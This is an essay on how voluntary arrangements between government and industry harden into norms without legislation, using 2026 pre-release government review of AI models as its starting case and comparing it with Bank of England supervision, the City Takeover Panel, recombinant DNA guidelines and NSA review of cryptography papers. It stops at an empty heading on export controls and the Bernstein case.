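# How informal arrangements between government and industry become norms without legislation: government review of AI models and earlier cases

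## What it takes for a voluntary practice to become a norm

In early September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed in an Axios interview that the Trump administration had reviewed Astra, a model the company was about to release (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). He said the process was voluntary, "But we of course did it." No statute required the review. After testifying to Congress in 2023, Altman had expected it to set up a basic framework for advanced AI, but it had not. The White House had a review procedure but did not plan to publish it.

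Governments have long steered industries through requests, undertakings and case-by-case consultations that no legislature has voted on. These are informal arrangements, which government and companies agree on or simply follow, though no statute or binding regulation requires them. Some fade, while others become norms. A practice is a norm when those involved expect one another to follow it, feel bound by it, and treat a departure as needing an excuse. Sometimes a legislature or an agency later writes the practice into a statute or binding regulation, which is called codification.

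Government review of AI models is a recent and disputed case. Government staff test or inspect frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, before the public can use them. In May 2026 David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, reportedly warned President Trump that a voluntary system could harden into de facto licensing, in which companies wait for official clearance although no law requires a licence (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). Lawyers who study states and constitutions have long examined this kind of hardening, and their tests are a reasonable place to begin once the formal alternatives are clear.

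### From statute to request

A US statute needs a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto. A company harmed by the statute can ask a court to strike it down, usually by arguing that it violates the Constitution. Otherwise the statute stays in force until Congress repeals it or it reaches its own expiry date, if it has one.

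Congress often leaves the detail to an agency, which then makes regulations that bind like a statute. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2021) describes the steps. The agency publishes its proposal and the legal authority for it, typically gives the public at least 30 days to comment, responds to the significant comments and publishes a final text, which in most cases cannot take effect for another 30 days. Anyone injured by the final rule can usually sue, and a court can throw it out if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its statutory authority, violated a constitutional right or skipped a required step. Repealing a regulation takes about as much work as making one, because an agency must generally follow the same procedure it used to issue the rule. Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) cites a 2015 Supreme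 Court decision for this requirement. Congress can also overturn a rule by joint resolution. However, an agency need not invite comments on a general statement of policy.

An executive order needs only the president's approval. Budget officials and government lawyers normally vet the draft under a procedure that President Kennedy laid down in 1962, but presidents face no penalty for ignoring it and have issued important orders without it, according to Richards (2021) in *Executive Orders*. The order has legal force only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated. Challengers usually sue the agency that carries out the order, because the Supreme Court does not allow direct review of the president's own acts under the statute that governs agencies. Executive orders direct federal employees and affect private citizens only indirectly, according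 to Good Authority's *Good to know executive orders and their cousins*, so their effect on companies is also indirect. Any later president can revoke an order with a signature, and President Biden reversed several of the first Trump administration's policies on Inauguration Day in 2021. The framework for reviewing models such as Astra goes back to one such order, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026.

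An agency and a company can sign an agreement without a legislative vote, public notice or a comment period. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that early in 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with frontier developers, through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to test models before release. Competitors and members of the public are not parties to such an agreement and will seldom have grounds to contest it. The agreement ends as its terms provide, or when one side stops cooperating.

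An official can make a request without anyone else's approval. Lawyers call it jawboning when an official presses a private party, by request or threat, to do something the official has not ordered by law. In June 2026 two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model at first to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. Courts have little basis for reviewing such a request. They review "final" agency action, which Harvard EELP describes as the end of a decision-making process from which rights or obligations flow, and a request creates neither on its face. The request lapses when the official drops it or the company refuses.

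A request can carry as much weight with a company as a regulation does, depending on who makes it. The government making the request may also be the company's customer, its investigator and the authority that controls its exports, and a sensible company will consider those roles when it replies.

### How scholars tell a norm from a habit

International lawyers face this problem with customary international law, the unwritten but binding rules that grow out of what states do. The UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2019) sets two requirements, each of which needs separate evidence. There must be a general practice that is widespread, representative and consistent, and states must follow it from a sense of legal right or obligation (*opinio juris*). Without the second element, the practice is only usage or habit. The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions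 on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* gives the example of red carpets, which governments regularly roll out for visiting heads of state without thinking that the law obliges them to.

The International Court of Justice's 1969 decision in the *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases* shows why the second element matters. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that Germany had to accept seabed boundaries drawn by equidistance, a method that places every point of the line equally far from the nearest coasts of the two countries. They cited other states that had used the method. The court answered that these examples were few, that most involved coasts facing each other rather than side by side, and that nothing showed the states had felt legally compelled. It added that they might have had other obvious reasons for choosing equidistance.

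Three points in the International Law Commission's commentary also apply to informal domestic arrangements. A practice needs some time to become custom, but no fixed period is required. A state that breaks a rule and then claims an exception strengthens the rule, because it concedes that it owed an explanation. Silence counts as acceptance only if a state knew of the practice, had time to respond and had some reason to. By that standard, a company that has never seen the terms of an unpublished arrangement cannot have accepted them by staying silent.

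A well-known difficulty with *opinio juris* is that if states must believe a practice is law before it can become law, it is hard to see how a new custom could start, except by mistake. One solution is to require only that early followers believe everyone *ought* to act this way, rather than that they are already legally required to. This weaker belief is the more useful one to look for in informal arrangements between companies and governments, where everyone knows there is no law.

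Constitutional lawyers in Britain and Canada use a test of roughly this weaker kind. Both systems of government rely heavily on conventions, which are political rules that officials regard as binding but courts have traditionally declined to enforce. To identify a convention, the British constitutional scholar Sir Ivor Jennings, quoted in Macfarlane's *The Place of Constitutional Conventions in the Constitutional Architecture* (2022), asked what the precedents are, whether the people involved believed that a rule bound them, and whether there is a reason for the rule. The British monarch can legally block a bill that Parliament has passed, but the convention of giving royal assent easily passes this test. Public Law for Everyone's *1,000 words* (2021) explains that monarchs have assented for centuries, that they feel obliged to, and that the reason for the rule is democracy.

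Most cases are less tidy, and experts often cannot agree whether some piece of conduct is a convention or merely usual, as Canada's Library of Parliament observes in *What Is a Constitutional Convention?* (2006). Its account of a 1981 case also shows what a convention can do without a court order behind it. The Canadian government wanted Britain to amend Canada's constitution over the objections of eight provinces. The Supreme Court of Canada found no legal bar but did find a convention that required substantial provincial consent. It could not enforce the convention. The federal government went back to the negotiating table anyway. (The claim that Commonwealth courts never enforce conventions has its own critics, among them Ahmed, Albert and Perry, in *Judging Constitutional Conventions*.)

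The American counterpart is the doctrine of historical gloss. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to avert a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court held this unlawful in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Felix Frankfurter agreed, but wrote separately that a systematic, unbroken executive practice, long pursued with Congress's knowledge and never questioned, could count as a gloss on the "executive Power" that the Constitution grants. He saw no such record for seizures of property. Executive orders are a better example. Richards notes that neither the Constitution nor any statute gives the president a general power to issue them, yet presidents have done so since Washington and the power is now beyond serious dispute.

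Later scholars have been more cautious about what Congress's silence means. American law professors Curtis Bradley and Trevor Morrison argued in 2012 that members of Congress often lack the incentive or the means to resist a president, so their inaction is weak evidence of consent. It seems right to be at least as cautious, and probably more so, about treating a company's silence as consent.

All three theories concern states or branches of government, so they apply to companies only by analogy. The UN General Assembly's text expressly excludes the conduct of anyone other than states and international organisations from the practice that creates custom. States are also formally equal, whereas a company deals with a government that can punish it, so it is hard to tell whether the company acts from duty or prudence. Altman's remark is ambiguous, since "voluntary" suggests that OpenAI felt free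 to skip the practice and "of course" suggests that it did not. The remark also does not show whether OpenAI's reason was obligation or prudence.

### Five markers

With that reservation, the theories yield five things to look for in an informal arrangement.

1. The practice is repeated. One passenger who stands on the right of an escalator shows nothing, while a station where nearly everyone does so every morning has a practice. International lawyers refuse to set a number, and they accept fewer instances where the occasion seldom arises. That allowance matters in an industry where only a handful of firms ever build a frontier model.

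2. People plan around it. Three families share the school run without a written rota, and one parent takes a job with an early start because of it. Frankfurter had something similar in mind in describing a practice that becomes part of the structure of government. An AI company would show this marker by leaving weeks for review in its launch schedule before anyone had asked.

3. Participants say that they ought to follow it. A dinner guest who arrives late and blames the train has conceded that guests should be on time. Statements of this sort are the best evidence of felt obligation, though they are cheap to make, and an insistence that the practice is purely optional counts on the other side.

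4. Departure is costly. Nobody calls the police about a person who jumps a queue, but that person may get some sharp remarks and a walk to the back. The penalty for breaching a constitutional convention is likewise political rather than legal.

5. It survives a change of officials. If an office stops work at four on Fridays under one manager, that may be the manager's kindness. If it still does so under the third, the staff have good reason to call it the way the office works.

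A practice can show some of the markers without the others, and the third is the one most likely to be missing. Companies might submit every model for review, schedule their launches around the reviews and fear the consequences of refusing, without thinking they owe the government anything. That would be de facto licensing without a norm, and it would probably last only as long as the fear did. A practice that people believe in is more likely to outlive the officials who began it, so the fifth marker is a useful check on the third, although it may take years to appear.

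### Codification, persistence and lapse

An informal practice can end up in law. American presidents kept to two terms from George Washington's time until Franklin Roosevelt won a third in 1940, and in 1951 the two-term limit became part of the Constitution. Codification can also come earlier. International lawyers distinguish among treaties that record an existing custom, complete one that is still forming, or start a new one, and a domestic statute can do any of the three. Codification allows courts to enforce the practice. Canadian judges will not enforce a convention as such, but they will enforce a statute that incorporates it, as Macfarlane explains. Codification also makes the practice harder to adjust, since any later change has to go through the formal procedure.

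Other practices last for generations without a statute, as royal assent has, and may gain legal effects. According to BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026), regulators and courts often use voluntary standards as reference points when they judge whether a business behaved reasonably. A company that ignores a voluntary standard may therefore have to defend that choice in a lawsuit. The organisation's example is an AI risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency.

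A voluntary practice can also lapse, sometimes quickly. In 2012 Canada's prime minister set up an advisory committee to recommend candidates for governor general and similar posts. The committee had a clear principle behind it, but the next prime minister, Justin Trudeau, abandoned it in 2017. Macfarlane takes the episode as evidence that one leader's announcement rarely makes a convention. The political scientist Peter Russell told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that once a prime minister declines to continue a convention, it is over. A written power is much harder to lose. Canadian courts upheld the appointment of eight extra senators in 1990 under a constitutional provision that no government had used before and many people had considered archaic.

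## Bank supervision and takeover rules in London before statute, to 2006

From 1946 the Bank of England also had a written power to issue binding directions to banks if the Treasury authorised it, but it never issued one. Instead it supervised banks mostly by talking to the people who ran them. People in the City, London's financial district, liked to say that the strongest force there was the Governor of the Bank raising his eyebrows. Fildes (1981), in the *Spectator*, attributed that authority to "custom, respect, and mutual convenience".

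### What gave a hint its force

The Bank's supervision grew out of its own dealings in the money market. Its Discount Office bought short-term debt there, so it had a commercial reason to know which firms were sound. According to *Clinical supervision* (Woods, 2026), the office at first watched only money-market firms and gradually turned to the banks after the First World War.

The Bank watched two groups most closely, discount houses and accepting houses. Discount houses could borrow from the Bank when the banking system ran short of cash. Accepting houses were merchant banks that guaranteed bills of exchange (tradable promises to pay), which the Bank was then willing to buy. Blunden (1975), the Bank official in charge of supervision, wrote in *The supervision of the UK banking system* that these firms "accepted supervision as the price of recognition".

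Other banks gained recognition in stages. A clearing bank (one of the large banks that settle payments) might grant a newcomer payment facilities, and later the newcomer might open an account at the Bank or join the official list of foreign exchange dealers. According to the Bank of England's *Supervision of banks and other deposit-taking institutions*, government departments kept several of the official lists but consulted the Bank about them, and the Bank took note of what other bankers thought. A banker who ignored a hint therefore risked losing favour with both the Bank and the rest of the City.

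Until 1967 the Principal of the Discount Office ran a light routine of supervision with a few deputies and about ten staff, who relied on one discussion a year of each bank's balance sheet. Bankers also dropped in to talk about their plans, as frankly, Blunden said, as they would in "the confession box". It is unclear how much supervision this amounted to, because two accounts conflict. The Bank's 1978 paper describes a role covering all fully recognised banks. In a 1987 speech, published by the Bank of England as *Supervision and central banking*, Blunden, by then Deputy Governor, called everyone except the discount and accepting houses "virtually unsupervised" before 1974. Blunden's account is probably more candid, since the Bank wrote the 1978 paper while arguing that a coming statute should preserve its methods.

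Hints worked less well on banks that did not need the Bank's favour. In the 1920s Governor Montagu Norman thought that Barclays and Lloyds were taking dangerous risks by buying banks overseas. He could not make them sell, so he denied the overseas subsidiaries access to the Bank's facilities. Woods reports that this had little immediate effect.

When the Bank was nationalised, section 4 of the *Bank of England Act 1946* gave it the power to ask bankers for information, make recommendations and, with Treasury authority, direct them to comply. *A balancing act in public ownership* (Hewitt, 2026) recounts that ministers also wanted a clause letting the Bank regulate the mix of assets each bank held, but Governor Thomas Catto talked them out of it. "One step at a time", he wrote in a note of the meeting. Hewitt suggests the unused power may have helped protect the Bank's independence. There is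 less reason to think it made banks follow the Bank's hints, because Norman was pressing banks long before 1946. The power also covered only firms that the Treasury had formally declared to be bankers, and the Treasury had declared none by 1978.

### Outside the circle

Any company could take deposits, and the Bank of England kept no regular contact with firms outside the banking sector proper until they became serious candidates for recognition. In the 1960s a group of these firms, called secondary or fringe banks, grew quickly. Official policy helped them, as the Bank acknowledged in its 1978 history of the episode. Ceilings on lending by recognised banks left good business to other firms. Then, under section 123 of the Companies Act 1967, the Board of Trade, a government department, began to certify firms as genuine banking businesses. The certificate only exempted a firm from the moneylending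 laws, and officials granted it without judging the firm's quality, but it looked like official approval.

The Bank considered extending its informal supervision to the fringe firms. The larger finance houses, which specialised in instalment credit, had volunteered to follow lending controls from 1965. Others resisted, and there were doubts about whether the 1946 Act could or should be used to compel them. The old bargain of bank status in return for close supervision was not an option either, because the Bank thought it misleading to give these firms that status, and they had little reason to accept close supervision without it.

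In 1971 the authorities lifted the ceilings instead, expecting the fringe to shrink once the banks could compete, but it kept growing. Fringe firms borrowed short-term from companies and banks and put the money into property development, which takes years to pay back. In November 1973 one of them, London and County Securities, could not renew its deposits, and lenders soon became afraid to lend to similar firms.

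The Bank organised a rescue through a committee with the English and Scottish clearing banks, which first met on 28 December 1973 and became known as the lifeboat. No statute obliged the clearing banks to join, but they agreed at once. They worried about foreign confidence in London, and most of the money withdrawn from the fringe banks was being deposited with them, so they could lend it back. The clearing bank with the closest ties to each troubled firm investigated it, and the committee supported only firms that it judged solvent. The members shared most of the risk according to their size, with the Bank taking 10%.

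The lifeboat had lent almost £400 million by the end of March 1974. In August its commitments approached £1,200 million, about 40% of the clearing banks' capital and reserves, and the clearing banks refused to commit more. The Bank could not order them to, so it carried the excess alone. Lifeboat support peaked at £1,285.4 million in March 1975. Of the 26 companies supported, eight later went into receivership or liquidation. A letter in The Spectator's *Call that a crisis?* (2008), citing Margaret Reid's history of the crisis, puts all the exceptional support given to troubled banks at about £3 billion.

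### The Banking Acts of 1979 and 1987

In the summer of 1974 the Bank extended supervision to about 100 banks and 60 other deposit-takers, which had to send in quarterly returns and come for interviews, though the Bank still had no statutory power to insist. The firms agreed because they hoped depositors would trust them more knowing that the Bank was supervising them. Blunden later doubted that this goodwill would have outlasted the crisis, or that the largest banks would have joined, if the government had not soon promised legislation. A European directive of December 1977 also required Britain to license deposit-takers formally. The Banking Act received royal assent on 4 April 1979 and, as a minister explained in Hansard's *Secondary banking safeguards*, gave the existing supervision a statutory basis. By then informal supervision of banks had run for about sixty years, counting from the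 end of the First World War, and the wider voluntary scheme for less than five.

Parliament kept some of the old deference in the new law. The Act separated "recognised banks" from "licensed deposit-takers" and applied most of the Bank's powers to the second group. The Chancellor, Nigel Lawson, told the Commons that supervisors had relied heavily on the integrity and cooperation of management at recognised banks (Hansard, 1985).

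Johnson Matthey Bankers was a recognised bank and one of the few firms that set London's daily gold price. Its loans grew from $47 million to more than $420 million in four years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shock Waves Rock Financial Community*. The Bank began asking questions in the second half of 1983 and accepted the assurances it got. When the firm failed to file its quarterly accounts in March 1984, the Bank waited until June. The firm turned out to have lent 120% of its capital to two clients. On 1 October 1984 the Bank bought it for £1, chiefly to protect the gold market. Lawson put the losses at £248 million and agreed that the Bank should have told him at the time about a further £100 million it had placed with the firm. The failure was in one way more embarrassing than those of 1973, because this firm was a well-established member of the City.

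The UK Parliament's *Banking Act 1987* (1987) ended the two-tier system, strengthened the Bank's powers to obtain information and gave statutory standing to a Board of Banking Supervision. Ministers introducing the bill had explained that most of the board's members would be independent of the Bank (Hansard, 1986). But Parliament left most of the standards to the Bank, and the two Acts changed how the Bank supervised less than whom it supervised. Blunden said the Bank still reserved its formal powers for the most serious cases, after informal channels had failed.

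### The Takeover Panel

A run of bitter takeover battles in the 1950s and 1960s, in which some shareholders got worse terms than others, prompted the City to write its own rules. In 1968 its institutions set up the Panel on Takeovers and Mergers, with the Bank of England's backing, to administer a code. The code's main principle is that bidders must treat the target company's shareholders equally. For example, a bidder who pays some of them more than the offer price must raise the offer for everyone.

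In *R v Panel on Takeovers and Mergers, ex parte Datafin plc* (1987), usually called *Datafin*, Sir John Donaldson, presiding in the Court of Appeal, described the Panel as operating "without visible means of legal support". The Panel had about twelve members. The Stock Exchange and associations of bankers, insurers, fund managers, accountants and industrial companies appointed most of them, and the Bank of England appointed the chairman and deputy. The Panel had no statutory powers and no contract with the firms it ruled on.

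Firms complied because they needed access to the market. The Panel warned in the code's introduction that anyone who broke the rules "cannot expect to enjoy those facilities", meaning those of the securities markets. It could reprimand an offender privately, censure it publicly or, in flagrant cases, seek to shut it out of the market temporarily or permanently. Other bodies carried out the heavier penalties. The Stock Exchange treated a breach found by the Panel as misconduct, for which it could expel a member. It did not let the member reopen the finding. The Department of Trade and Industry could use its statutory powers. An offender could appeal only to the Panel's own appeal committee.

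No trade union had a seat on the Panel, although takeovers affect employees as well as shareholders. Bidders from outside the City bodies also had to follow rules they had no part in making. Managers of McCorquodale, a printing firm, formed Datafin to bid for it in competition with Norton Opax. The Kuwait Investment Office bought McCorquodale shares during the contest. It had also underwritten part of Norton Opax's offer and would earn a higher commission if that offer succeeded. Datafin complained that Norton Opax and the Kuwait Investment Office were acting in concert. If they were, the code's limits on Norton Opax's share purchases would also have applied to the Kuwaiti ones. The Panel found no agreement between them and dismissed the complaint on 24 November 1986, and Datafin went to court the next day.

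The Panel's counsel argued that judges could review only bodies whose power came from a public source, such as a statute. Counsel said that if the Panel behaved badly, the markets would stop supporting it or Parliament would step in. Donaldson asked how long that would take, and who would help the victims in the meantime. The court held that it could review the Panel because the Panel in practice formed part of the government's system for regulating the City, was backed by statutory penalties, had a duty to act judicially and did not get its power solely from the consent of those it governed.

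The Panel had also argued that companies would use lawsuits to stall bids, and the judges largely met this concern. Donaldson said courts should normally let a Panel decision stand while a bid was running and correct any error afterwards by declaring what the Panel should have done. Datafin lost on the facts. The test has attracted criticism, and Administrative Law Matters' *Datafin Redux* concedes that one can fairly call it very broad, even question-begging.

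A European directive, rather than a scandal, ended the Panel's informal period after 38 years. The explanatory notes to the *Companies Act 2006* (2006) cite the EU's Takeovers Directive as the reason for the change and state that the Panel would keep considerable autonomy. The Panel already acted in some ways like a public regulator. It normally published proposed rule changes for comment, as it did for this change in *The Implementation of the Takeovers Directive* (2005). Statute also let the Panel ask the courts to enforce its rulings. In a case decided by Briggs (2024), it asked the High Court for orders to make people comply with rulings from 2023.

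### The case for informality and the case against

Speed is the best-supported argument for the informal method. The Bank had the lifeboat operating within weeks and a much wider supervisory scheme within months. Blunden pointed out that the Department of Trade and Industry could not have acted without legislation. The Panel likewise has to rule while a bid is still in progress.

Defenders also valued supervisors' judgement. Blunden argued that a ratio of capital to deposits could be a danger signal at one bank and harmless at another. He also argued that banks held to identical rules might all succumb to the same shock, as a genetically uniform population can be vulnerable to disease. Lawson noted that rigid American rules had not prevented the collapse of Continental Illinois, a large bank that the US authorities had to rescue. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks rules are enough,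 but it does not excuse how supervisors judged Johnson Matthey Bankers.

The Panel also expected firms to follow the spirit of its rules. It believed that some of its principles of fairness between shareholders "would not easily lend themselves to legislation", and it told firms that legal advice on the code was no substitute for asking its staff. This made evasion harder, but it also meant that anyone unsure of the rules had to ask the people who enforced them.

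After the Bank of England rescued Johnson Matthey, Labour's Oonagh McDonald said that the time for informal control of banking had passed. Her colleague Roy Hattersley asked why the Bank had saved this firm after letting Stone Platt, a textile machinery maker, fail in 1982. Woods, speaking in 2026 as head of the UK's banking regulator, favoured supervisory judgement but warned that close contact with banks carries an unusually high risk of capture, in which supervisors come to see things as the banks do. He added that without clear rules, banks cannot know what is expected of them and legislatures struggle to hold supervisors to account.

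The Panel fared better than the Bank's supervision, probably because its rules were public and applied to anyone making a bid covered by the code. The Bank supervised firms according to their standing, so it overlooked fringe firms and was too patient with a respected one. Both systems depended on a community whose members cared what the others thought of them. By 1987 this worried Blunden, because foreign firms with little experience of non-statutory authority were arriving in London. In his view, they, and increasingly the British banks competing with them, tended to think "more in terms of rights than of duties".

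## Voluntary review of gene-splicing and cryptography research in the United States, 1974 to 2019

The City's informal rules held among people who did business with each other every day. American molecular biologists in the early 1970s were a similarly small group, and they restrained themselves before any official asked them to. American cryptographers were also a small group, but the first call for restraint came in 1977 from an intelligence agency employee, who warned that their publications might be illegal. The biologists ended up with a federal committee that reviewed individual cases for more than forty years, while the cryptographers' system was much less demanding and lasted little more than ten.

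### From a pause to a set of rules

In recombinant DNA research, or gene-splicing, scientists join DNA from different organisms and put it into a living cell, usually a bacterium, which copies it. Yi (2025) traces the first safety worries to 1971 and Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford. Janet Mertz, a graduate student there, planned to put DNA from SV40, a tumour virus, into bacteria. *E. coli*, the bacterial species usually used in laboratories, lives in the human gut, and other scientists feared that an escaped strain might carry tumour genes into people. The laboratory dropped the experiment. According to the National Academies' *Governmental Regulation of Biotechnology*, a group of researchers wrote to the president of the National Academy of Sciences in 1973 about the technique's promise and possible hazards.

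In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses. The signatories could not enforce this pause, but researchers seem to have kept to it. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, this was the first time scientists in any discipline had voluntarily halted experiments in a new field.

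More than 140 scientists from the United States and twelve other countries met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. They agreed that most gene-splicing work could resume if the precautions matched the risk, and that a few experiments should wait. The organisers left deliberate misuse and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Nearly everyone there was a scientist, apart from a few lawyers and some reporters.

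The 1974 letter had also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of this research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee drafted the guidelines, the public commented, and the NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, issued them in June 1976.

The guidelines required researchers to combine physical and biological containment. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory where staff worked carefully, to P4, a sealed suite with airlocks and showers of the kind built for lethal germs. Biological containment depended on the organism used. EK1 meant the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which already survives poorly in the gut. EK2 meant a strain so weakened that no more than about one cell in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 meant an EK2 strain that had also passed tests in animals.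 A weaker organism could make up for a less secure room. For example, cloning random pieces of monkey DNA required either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. The guidelines ruled out a few experiments, such as cloning the gene for botulinum toxin.

The advisory committee dealt with questions that these categories did not settle. It considered individual experiments, recommended exceptions and examined each weakened strain before NIH certified it. A committee at each university checked the university's own facilities.

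### Companies, Congress and Cambridge

NIH could impose its 1976 guidelines on gene-splicing researchers because it funded their work. The guidelines bound only NIH-supported research, but other federal agencies then agreed to require compliance from the researchers they funded (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Companies that paid for their own research had no grant to lose, and NIH had no statutory power over industry. In 1977 a federal interagency committee concluded that existing law did not clearly cover all gene-splicing research, and it recommended a new statute.

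Many companies followed the guidelines anyway. They wanted to discourage legislation and avoid conflict with neighbours, and a company that had ignored the national safety rules would have struggled to defend itself in court after an accident. From 1978 the guidelines also required special approval for growing more than 10 litres of gene-spliced bacteria, which any manufacturer would eventually need to do. Drug companies asked for this approval although nobody could force them to. In 1980 NIH opened a formal scheme for these voluntary submissions, with protection for trade secrets. It is hard to know how fully the companies complied, because federal inspectors had no right to check.

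Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978, most of which would have extended the guidelines to everyone. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have set up an independent commission to regulate the research. Scientific societies lobbied hard against it, and new evidence suggested that the danger was smaller than people had feared at Asilomar. Supporters of legislation also disagreed about whether federal rules should override stricter local ones. Kennedy gave up on his bill in September 1977. A House bill got through committee in 1978 but never reached a floor vote. Companies' voluntary compliance probably also hurt the bills, since the main practical argument for a statute was that the guidelines did not cover industry.

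Some towns and states did pass laws, including Cambridge, Massachusetts. Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory there in 1976, and some of its own biologists objected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings. The city council asked for a pause and had a panel of residents, none of whom worked on gene-splicing, study the question for several months. The panel recommended allowing the work under the NIH guidelines with some additions, and the council adopted this as an ordinance in February 1977. The ordinance covered everyone in the city, so a biotechnology company in Cambridge had to obey rules that competitors in places without such laws could treat as optional.

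### Forty years of loosening

In June 1977 specialists in gut bacteria met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and largely agreed that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ. NIH scientists put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, exposed mice to the bacteria, and found them far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH substantially revised the guidelines in December 1978 and then amended them about every three months. It also added more members from outside science to the advisory committee. By the early 1980s most experiments no longer needed federal approval in advance.

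Regulatory agencies gradually took over the review of projects that companies had been submitting voluntarily. In 1984 the staff of a congressional subcommittee praised the NIH committee's leadership but advised it to stop reviewing projects that received no NIH money. They wanted the Environmental Protection Agency and other agencies to do more. Two years later the White House divided oversight of biotechnology products among agencies that already had statutory powers over food, drugs, pesticides and plants. Congress had still not passed a law specifically on gene-splicing.

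The committee turned to gene therapy, in which doctors put new genetic material into patients. It reviewed proposed trials one by one, in public. But the law already required the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to clear the same trials, and in the 1990s NIH gave up its power to approve them, though the committee continued to discuss them. NIH paused the individual reviews in August 2018 while it asked for comments on ending them, and made the change final in April 2019. Officials said that the science was no longer so new and that the FDA's review made a second one unnecessary. Following the guidelines remained a condition of funding, and a few experiments, such as making a dangerous microbe resistant to the drugs that treat it, still needed the NIH director's approval. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Money and murder* describes the safety protocols agreed at Asilomar as still in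 force in the United States.

### A voluntary review for cryptographers

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects those of the US government. Until the mid-1970s, almost no one else in the country did research on cryptography. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. In July 1977 a man named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a conference that would include more of them. He warned that the institute and its authors might be breaking arms export law.

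The warning was plausible because the rules covered technical data as well as equipment. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reports that officials had applied them to open scientific meetings within the United States, reasoning that a foreigner who heard a talk might take the data abroad. In Corrigan-Gibbs's (2014) account, journalists at *Science* found out that Meyer worked for the NSA. Stanford's lawyer thought that publication was legal, but told Hellman that the university could not go to jail for him if a court disagreed. Hellman presented his students' work at the conference that October to spare them the risk, and the government took no action. The NSA maintained that Meyer had acted on his own.

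The Patent Office soon caused another dispute when it imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device that George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had applied to patent. If he disclosed the principles of his invention, he faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The government lifted the order in June 1978, after protests from Davida and his university and considerable press coverage.

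The NSA's new director, Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, asked an internal panel whether to do nothing about publication, seek a law, or try voluntary compliance. Inman had a bill drafted, but it made no progress because Congress wanted to free trade from military restrictions and the Carter administration wanted less Pentagon control over academic life. Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* quotes the Justice Department's view that the export regulations were unconstitutional insofar as they restrained private-sector scientists from disclosing their ideas. In 1979 Inman appealed to the public in a speech, saying that open publication was harming national security and that he would ask for statutory powers unless the two sides could find another solution.

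The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the group considered and rejected compulsory review, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. None of its members had sought a security clearance for the work.

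In early 1981 the group recommended a two-year trial of voluntary review. The NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to journals. The agency would reply promptly and, as far as it could, explain any changes or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five. The NSA's director would choose two of its members and the president's science adviser the other three. Nobody would have to submit a paper, and an author who did could ignore the NSA's advice.

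Davida, the only member to dissent, argued that basic research was hard to separate from knowledge of working systems, and that weak encryption in business was a greater danger to the country than open publication. He also worried that voluntary review could lead to compulsory review. A panel advising the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funded much of the academic work, called the scheme unnecessary and likely to drive American researchers away from the most advanced work in the field.

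Neither fear came true. Wallerstein counted about 46 papers in the scheme by 1982 and Landau counted 35, but both report that the NSA raised concerns about only two. Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* reports that the number of papers had passed 500 by January 1988. The agency no longer gave exact figures and said only that it had asked for changes to a small number of papers. At least one researcher withheld a paper at the NSA's request.

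Researchers cooperated mainly because the review was little trouble. They got a prompt reply, remained free to publish, and perhaps prevented the law that Inman had threatened. Some had never objected to telling the NSA what they were doing. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) already sent the agency its cryptography results when it sent them to colleagues for comment. Still, the norm was weak. The main American society of computer scientists encouraged authors to submit their papers for review but did not ask whether they had, and authors who skipped the review did not have to explain why. The scheme did not cover foreign researchers unless they chose to take part, nor did it cover companies and programmers who wrote software rather than papers.

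Accounts differ on how long the cryptography review lasted. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it lasted a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. *Codes, Keys and Conflicts* (Landau, Kent and colleagues, 1994) describes the review, which began as a two-year experiment, as still going on thirteen years later. The 1994 report is probably the better evidence, because its panel included an NSA official and was describing the present. No one seems to have abolished the review, but it mattered less as the number of people working on cryptography grew far beyond the few dozen colleagues it had suited.

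### Export controls and the Bernstein case

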